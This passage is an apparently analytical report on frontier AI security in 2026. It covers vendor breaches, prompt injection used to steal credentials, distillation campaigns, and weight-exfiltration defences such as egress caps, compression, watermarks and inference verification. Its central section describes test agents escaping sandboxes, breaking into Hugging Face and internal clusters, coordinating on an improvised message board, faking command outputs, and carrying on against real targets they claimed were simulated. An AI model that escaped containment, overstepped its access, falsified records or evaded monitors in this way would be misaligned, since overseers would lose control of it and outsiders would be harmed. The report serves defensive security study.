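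The second break-in began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach those machines and run a program of their own. They got internal data, payment histories, datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include models that customers had adapted for their own use, though Greig's account doesn't indicate that the criminals took any.

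This second breach is more worrying for a frontier developer because the attackers needed only a day to get from a provider's systems to a customer's development machines, and frontier developers rent computing too. The breach also affected companies that had never dealt with the cloud provider. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion, which makes workplace software, about an incident. On 6 November, 13 days after the criminals got into the development machines, it told Notion that intruders might have reached its customers' data.

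Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks that Google's investigators call "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some lost as much as $1 million in total before they cut the criminals off. These criminals wanted to use the models or resell access to them at someone else's expense, which they can do with a stolen key and without the weights.

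### What attackers do with AI

Public accounts of the break-ins above rarely say whether the intruders used AI. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives more detail on how hackers use it. The hackers it describes used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than the Mythos class, so their attacks understate what the best models could now do.

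One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020 and describes as Russian-speaking and financially motivated, attacked AI companies directly. After stealing data from hotel-booking and payment companies, it planted malicious instructions where an AI vendor's automated testing system would read them. This caused the system to reveal its stored credentials, including keys to several companies' models. The group then switched to the stolen keys for its attacks, including further attacks on the vendor.

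The group then used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach one, but all of them failed, and Anthropic reports that the group never got into Anthropic's systems. Still, a criminal group with no known state backing thought an unreleased model was worth attacking so many companies for. The use of planted instructions is hard to classify as a human or a software problem. A model followed instructions in text that it should have treated as data, and no ordinary patch will reliably prevent that.

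A French-speaking political activist also used stolen keys for a month, and criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. The key's owner pays for the attack, and the activity appears under the owner's name, which makes it harder for the AI company to find the real user. This weakens any safeguard that depends on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and the programmes that give trusted users wider access.

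Some attackers did use AI to find unknown flaws, so AI-assisted zero-days are no longer confined to tests. The Chinese-speaking group that examined network appliances, two of whose members were undergraduates, also searched a major intrusion-detection product for flaws. It found several that were previously unknown and confirmed them on its own test machines. An attacker who can disable such a product may then be able to work unseen. The French-speaking activist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for managing websites, to gain administrator rights on at least four sites. These targets were much easier than a well-defended AI company.

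A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, used AI at every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. It used AI to check whether security products detected its malicious programs and to rewrite any that were detected until they no longer were. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to offer guests malicious downloads. Its targets were mostly connected with Ukraine, but the same method could work on an AI researcher who uses a laptop on hotel Wi-Fi during a conference.

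Anthropic can observe only attackers who use Claude, and it reports only those it caught. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines would not appear in its report. The cases therefore show what attackers have done, but not how common it is, and they probably underrepresent the most careful groups.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation gives outsiders some of a model's abilities without a copy of the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the US agency for electronic intelligence, joined the FBI and CISA in accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

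The companies hid behind fraudulent accounts and resellers known as transfer stations, which disguise where a request comes from. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not claim the government directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

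Anthropic's own counts give an idea of the scale:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges. In February Anthropic had reported 16 million, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. The two figures cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic, so the campaigns did not necessarily grow twelvefold.

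The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers, because it is valuable for training another model. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and returns a short reference code for it. Moonshot saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. DeepSeek used the same method. Both companies exploited a design flaw in Anthropic's service rather than breaking in.

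Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's public Fable model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the protection there was weaker. With stolen weights, they could have avoided the safeguards. According to rud.is, Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but different filters around it. If so, anyone who stole the weights from the servers that run Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

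People disagree about how useful a distilled copy is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the campaigns. In Anthropic's experiments, models improved greatly from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, including in dangerous areas that the exchanges barely covered. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but it also has the best data on what they took.

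### The record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be the case a year later. But weights have leaked after developers gave copies to outsiders. In 2023 someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models.

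The lack of confirmed thefts is only partly reassuring, because a theft might not become public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the company may not notice the intrusion. Anthropic discovered the misuse of Mythos Preview only after an outside tip. It found three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed old test records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. After it discovered the gap in its contractors' filters, Anthropic wrote that it now thought other undiscovered problems of that kind were more likely.

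A company that notices a theft may not announce it. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. A state that stole weights could run them on its own machines, where outsiders would have little chance of recognising the model.

### How the intruders got in

| Case | Way in | Did a software flaw help? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Not public | Not known |
| Anthropic's draft files | Wrongly configured website system | Only a mistake in a setting |
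| Claude Code's source code | Anthropic exposed it by accident | No |
| Mercor | Compromised open-source program | Not known |
| Mythos Preview | Contractors' access | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| Fireworks, first breach | Not public | Not known |
| Fireworks, second breach | Cloud provider | Not known |

Intruders got in through suppliers or contractors in three of the seven cases, while a flaw in code is known to have helped in only one. This gives some support to the view that people and suppliers matter more than flaws. But in four cases nobody outside the investigation can say whether the intruders used a flaw, and in the Mythos Preview case the flaw became public months after the first reports. That break-in also involved both a supplier and a flaw, so the two explanations can overlap.

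Break-ins that stay hidden probably involve software flaws more often than the known ones do. Criminals who demand a ransom reveal their own break-ins, and anyone can see files left open on the internet, but a spy with a zero-day tries to leave no trace. None of the intruders in the table is known to have reached a frontier model's weights, so their methods are a poor guide to what stealing those weights would take.

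## When a company's own models broke into systems

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. They also took control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI. No person directed either attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

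### The test and the missed warnings

The models were working on ExploitGym, the set of 898 flaws described earlier. In each task, a model must exploit a flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

Each copy of a model worked as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The sandboxes shared one service, JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own machines and let it connect to the internet to fetch packages.

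An internal OpenAI research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a small role. The internal model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in teams. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed. It tried to attack Artifactory to get online. The attempt failed, but it is worrying because the task had nothing to do with hacking. Later that month, other agents used Artifactory to leave each other notes and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this, but the people who later handled the security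 response didn't know how significant it was.

On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to become its administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that the agents controlled it.

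OpenAI rebuilt the service, quickly blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that exploited two previously unknown flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process its customers' data. One flaw revealed passwords and keys, and the other let the agents run their own commands.

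From there, the agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator or similar access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to the company's databases, internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related test.

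OpenAI and Hugging Face at first thought that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI-testing organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. According to the report, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

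METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Some others found the board but refused to take part.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it. The company had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

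OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the keys.

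Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its keys and reported the break-in to the police. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and removed Artifactory from the test environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the research model. JFrog published fixes for Artifactory, and Willison noted that the release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Other companies that ran Artifactory then had to install the new version before attackers learned from the fixes how to exploit the flaws.

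### The attack inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, separately from the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 July, one agent used another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to replace a trusted software package with its own version. It was trying to take over the target in its test. OpenAI found no sign that any machine had run the package, but the same method could tamper with other work that relies on a shared package service, possibly including training.

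The attack on 19 July went further. Agents took over the machine that ran Artifactory by using a Linux flaw. The flaw and a method of exploiting it were both already public. The agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of computers that supported the sandboxes, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also set up connections that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. If so, outsiders could have taken advantage of the break-in.

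OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, but people responded too slowly to prevent most of this. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

Earlier break-ins also made later ones easier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found material for making login credentials, left behind by earlier agents, and used it to give itself administrator access. Deleting the accounts an AI intruder created is therefore not enough if another model can find the tools the intruder left behind.

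### Whether the agents could have reached weights

OpenAI has not said whether the stolen secrets or the agents' control of the cluster could have given access to stored model weights. It reported that the incident did not affect customer data or products, but gave no similar assurance about weights. METR couldn't settle the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded both the extent of the break-in and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

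There are some reasons to think the agents would have needed further access to reach the weights. A sandbox carries out a model's actions, but the model itself normally runs on other machines, so control of the sandboxes' cluster does not automatically give access to the weights. No published account describes an agent looking for or copying weights.

Afterwards, OpenAI moved saved copies of the research model to restricted storage, removed them from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. It may have decided that the copies had been too easy to reach, or it may just have wanted to stop its own staff from using a dangerous model.

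The incident also doesn't show that a model could move a full set of weights out of the company. Agents brought a 731-megabyte file into OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, but that is less than a thousandth of a terabyte, and it travelled in the opposite direction. The agents did get around a ban on internet access by using a permitted service, so an egress limit would have to cover such services as well as the sandboxes.

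### The model as an insider threat

Login checks, security keys and firewalls mostly keep outsiders away from a company's systems, and do little against a model that the company itself starts on an internal machine. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for Artifactory, which they used in June to make themselves administrators. This is a real case that supports Gekker and colleagues' proposal to treat models as possible insiders.

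A model is more dangerous than a disgruntled employee in some ways and less dangerous in others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, and one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours. But a company can record everything a model does, read much of its reasoning and switch it off. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't used them on these tests. When it later ran its improved monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

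Those records are useful only if the model can't falsify them. METR found clear signs that agents had faked the results of some commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records, or about 7%. The cases it found were small experiments, and the preparations for them were visible. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors used different records from the ones METR received.

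Outsiders might also be able to direct a model that is already inside a system by leaving messages in a service it reads. One agent hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems because it judged this to be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The published accounts don't mention outsiders posting such messages in July, but criminals had already used planted instructions against an AI vendor's testing system.

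OpenAI had asked these models to hack and had removed their usual safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about what its products would do for customers. In later experiments, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. But training and internal tests often run without these protections, and the agent with the spreadsheet tried to break out during ordinary training.

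### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. It found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched far more widely and found no other case as serious. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

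| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' systems, but stopped when it realised they were real |
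| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to end its task |

Because none of these models had to find a flaw to get out, the incidents provide much less evidence than OpenAI's about whether a model can defeat its developer's defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's internal security played no part in the first three incidents. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes, it found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems, although models had exploited various configuration mistakes. The company still lists its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks it has to defend against.

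The incidents are better evidence of what models will do once they have an internet connection. Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model admitted that it might cause harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

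One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably in tests. A company that relies on a model's reasoning to detect an insider should probably have a second monitor that looks only at the model's actions.

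The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem, though it had provided internet access on purpose. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of the runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### A test with decoys

OpenAI then built a test to see whether its models would do the same thing again. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added simulated security systems as decoys, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into these systems in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran both models without its usual protections against hacking.

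GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that the decoys could lure a model, which makes Astra's zero more informative than it would be alone. Astra also solved some of the tasks properly, so it wasn't simply refusing to work. OpenAI had trained it to respect security restrictions, and this training may have worked.

But Astra may have recognised the decoys. Models often suspect they are being tested, and a more capable one may be better at noticing when a tempting target looks artificial. If Astra behaved well because it suspected a trap, it might behave differently when it found a real weakness during ordinary work. OpenAI's announcement did not report how often Astra voiced such suspicions.

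A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after they had stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. Neither Anthropic's 30% nor OpenAI's zero is a reliable estimate of how often a model would attack real systems.

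Even without this problem, a result of zero would not rule out rare failures. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many tests it ran. If it ran 1,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a batch of 20,000 agents would include about 60 that attacked their surroundings. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and over 90% of the agents active there when the attack began soon joined the attack. OpenAI's description of the test does not mention messages from other agents, so Astra may not have faced that kind of pressure.

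Anthropic's replays suggest a better approach, in which testers take a record of real work, change the evidence given to the model step by step, and see when its behaviour changes. It is more reassuring if a model stays within its limits whether the targets look real or simulated than if it avoids a single set of decoys. Companies can also check the records of ordinary internal work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

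### The cost to OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and other controls. It then continued with smaller runs but held back larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, until it had set stricter requirements for them. On 28 August, more than five weeks after it had linked its models to the break-in, it restarted the large run it had paused. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

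OpenAI did not say how much the delay cost, but wrote that the work had come "at significant cost". It had also moved staff from other projects to security and safety. At the Black Hat security conference in August, it had said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Stopping the ExploitGym run after the alert on 27 June would almost certainly have cost less, if OpenAI had also investigated how the agents got out.

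Anthropic accepted delays as well, although its models had not broken through its defences. It paused its hacking tests and, for several weeks, suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models. By the end of August, it had resumed most of this training, but some high-risk tasks still needed human review.

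## Experiments in keeping weights safe after a break-in

Over about two weeks in June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents used at least five previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on. A company with valuable weights should therefore expect an eventual break-in. Researchers have been testing which defences still help after one. Most make theft slower or easier to notice, while a few aim to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the machine they run on.

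### Egress limits and the size of the file

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, if the company stores each parameter in 8 bits. The time a thief needs to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Compressing the weights shortens this time in proportion.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
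|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 3.2 hours | 13 days |

The limit has to cover all of a company's sites together. If ten sites each have a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who gets into all of them can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days instead of 93.

A research cluster might manage with an outbound cap of 1 megabit per second, but a popular chatbot could not. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, considered a service that sends out about a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 93 megabits per second. A cap that allowed this traffic would also let a thief who could use the whole connection steal a one-terabyte model in a day.

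In the 2024 Redwood Research post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful. Greenblatt reasoned that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. If customers wanted far more than that, the company would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. The company could also keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the data centre and compress the answers before sending them out. Greenblatt guessed there was a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

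The guess about lifetime output looks too low for today's most popular models. At about four bytes per token, a terabyte of text is 250 billion tokens, so the service in the 2025 study would generate a trillion tokens in four days. The argument is stronger for a model that only the company's own staff use. Greenblatt also warned that intruders could secretly run the model on the company's machines without copying the weights out. An egress limit would do little to prevent this.

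Compressing the answers has become more practical since then. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to predict a larger model's text, so that only the unpredictable part had to be sent. This shrank chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. Asking the larger model to shorten its answer first reduced this to about 3% on mathematics problems. If all of a service's traffic shrank tenfold, the company could lower its cap tenfold, and a theft would take ten times as long.

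The researchers also tried a much stricter limit, in which a strong model could send only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker one. The weaker model wrote a solution, asked ten questions about it and then revised it. On one set of school mathematics problems that only stronger models had solved, it corrected 23% of its wrong answers this way. But it corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the benefit came from checking its work. The strong model could also see the correct solutions while it answered, which it could not do in normal use. A company could limit its most dangerous model in this way, but customers would probably notice that the model was less useful.

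An egress limit does much less for training methods, which are far more compact than weights.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies often compress their models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps the thief. They compressed open models, retrained them for a while, and compared them with the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

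A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% in its original 16-bit form. After retraining, it scored 54.9% at 1.15 bits per parameter and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing, so the retraining alone can't explain the results.

A larger model, with seven billion parameters, lost much more, falling from a score of 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, although it had only a twentieth of the retraining. The study's summary reports 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the upper end is thin. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, for which the researchers measured how closely the restored numbers matched the originals but did not fully test what the restored model could do. The study has no results for models close in size to a frontier developer's best.

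To estimate the effect on a theft, the researchers imagined an intruder who controls a chatbot's servers and hides data in its answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. The stolen model has 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, and the intruder shrinks it 32-fold, slightly further than any version they tested on the exam. Their formula gives these times:

| What the chatbot produces | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
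|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

The type of output matters as much as the compression, because images and sound take up far more data than text and so leave more room to hide things. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the ones that assemble images and sound. The language model's servers could then have a much lower limit.

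The benefit of compression to the thief also depends on how likely the company is to notice the theft. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, as the study assumed, compressing a chatbot that produces text and images raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 89% to over 99%. If the chance of detection were 5% per day, compression would raise the thief's chance from 0.2% to 83%. A company that relies on its security team to notice a slow theft should therefore base its egress limit on the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the file it stores.

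### Watermarks and other changes to the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of protecting weights by changing them. Training a model to make its weights harder to compress increased the size of a compressed copy by only 3% to 10%. That would add about two days to the 23 days for the 2-bit copy in the first table.

Another defence rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could undo much of this rearrangement. They recovered a working layer of a small model with little computation, although recovering the whole model was much harder.

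The researchers considered watermarking the most promising approach. The owner makes tiny changes to the weights to encode a hidden message, such as the date and the data centre where that copy was running. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip, and the researchers could still read the whole message after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens.

They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it. A thief might also damage it by accident, since repairing the compressed models took between 50 million and a billion tokens of retraining, far more than the watermark was tested against. If a stolen copy turns up, a watermark helps the owner prove where it came from and which site leaked it, but it doesn't prevent the theft. A criminal who sells the weights might be caught this way, but a state that keeps them to itself probably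 would not.

### Checking answers for hidden data

Inference verification checks whether a model's answers come from a given set of weights. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) A model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. In the 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding differences between machines could have changed the model's choice at only about 2% of tokens.

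An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of the tokens. The researchers proposed recording every prompt, seed and answer, and having a separate, well-protected server rerun a random sample of them. This takes much less computing time than running the model twice, because the server can check all the tokens of an answer at once instead of generating them one by one.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that an intruder who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for stolen data, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200. Their calculation did not include compression, but reducing the weights from 8 bits to 2 would cut the 200 days to 50.

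This calculation assumes that the intruder has not also broken into the checking server or altered the records, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to send data out. An unknown flaw could break any of these assumptions and defeat the scheme. But the checking server can be small and cut off from other systems, which should make it easier to defend than the servers that handle customer requests.

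Turning suspicious tokens into a useful alarm has been harder. The 2025 study left that step to whoever deployed the system. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) used that study's classification to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. The system missed every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, and it raised false alarms on all of the normal traffic in that comparison.

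Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers, and they designed it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught the intruder who didn't know the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seed was much harder to catch. On one model, the method never caught this intruder within 250 answers, even at the highest leak rate tested, 0.03 bits per token.

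At that rate, stealing a large model would take a very long time. But 250 answers as long as those in the test would carry about 2,000 bits, enough for several encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks could expose small secrets. If the company keeps encrypted copies of its weights elsewhere, a thief could find the key to one of them more useful than a few thousand bits of the model.

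Verification can also reveal tampering, which an egress limit can't. MATS, a research training programme, describes a related method that needed only 300 tokens of output to detect when someone had replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits. Such compression changes nearly every weight. An attacker who made the model misbehave only in response to a rare trigger would be harder to catch, because the sample might not include an affected answer. Verification would also miss any change made before the company created its reference copy, because the copy would contain the same change.

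In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) reported on 19 October that it had built a prototype of inference verification that runs on its live service. As part of this work, it began cryptographically signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems, so it can detect any changes to them on the way. This has already revealed one rare, harmless error.

The prototype's main purpose was to detect tampering. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the models serve the attackers' goals. Anthropic has not said how often the prototype raises false alarms or whether it can detect weights hidden in answers. One of its employees co-wrote both studies on detecting hidden copying, so the company presumably knows about the problems with alarms.

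The organisers of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifiable inference, suggest that an outside auditor could use the same technique to check that a company is running the model that others tested.

### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network, so an attacker on the internet can't reach the flaws in its software. A company could isolate training, research and the models it uses only internally, but not its public service.

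In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a draft design for keeping model weights safe after a break-in, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and they developed the draft with security staff from several AI companies. The weights would sit in enclaves, which are closed-off sections of an isolated network. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and signed. Hardware would limit how much data could leave the enclave, and staff would carry anything larger on encrypted disks. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device alone would not expose the traffic.

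The hardware limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, which is another reason to base the limit on the model's compressed size.

Following the design could make training and patching harder. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites could no longer exchange data fast enough. That would be a problem for companies such as Anthropic that keep adding sites. Patches would also have to pass the same checks as other new code, so known flaws might remain unpatched longer inside the network than outside.

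Companies also still have to let data in. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through the service that supplied them with software, and training data could carry hidden attacks. The draft requires companies to hold new data in a separate area and screen it, but its authors don't think current methods detect such attacks well enough to stop a capable state.

Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. On 5 May, it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. It postponed its study of them from May to September to work on more general security improvements. On 19 October, it reported that it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and that it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

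Anthropic did not explain the change. The trials may have gone better than it expected, or the new plan may be more modest, since isolating some of the servers that run models is easier than isolating a whole research staff's work. It has not published the productivity loss it measured or said whether "isolated" means fully disconnected. It also put little effort into physical security to match, which the SL5 draft treats as the foundation for everything else.

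### Hardware that keeps weights sealed

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing protects them while they are in use. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the rest of the machine never gets. Before anyone sends data there, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The weights' owner can refuse to release the decryption key if the record is wrong.

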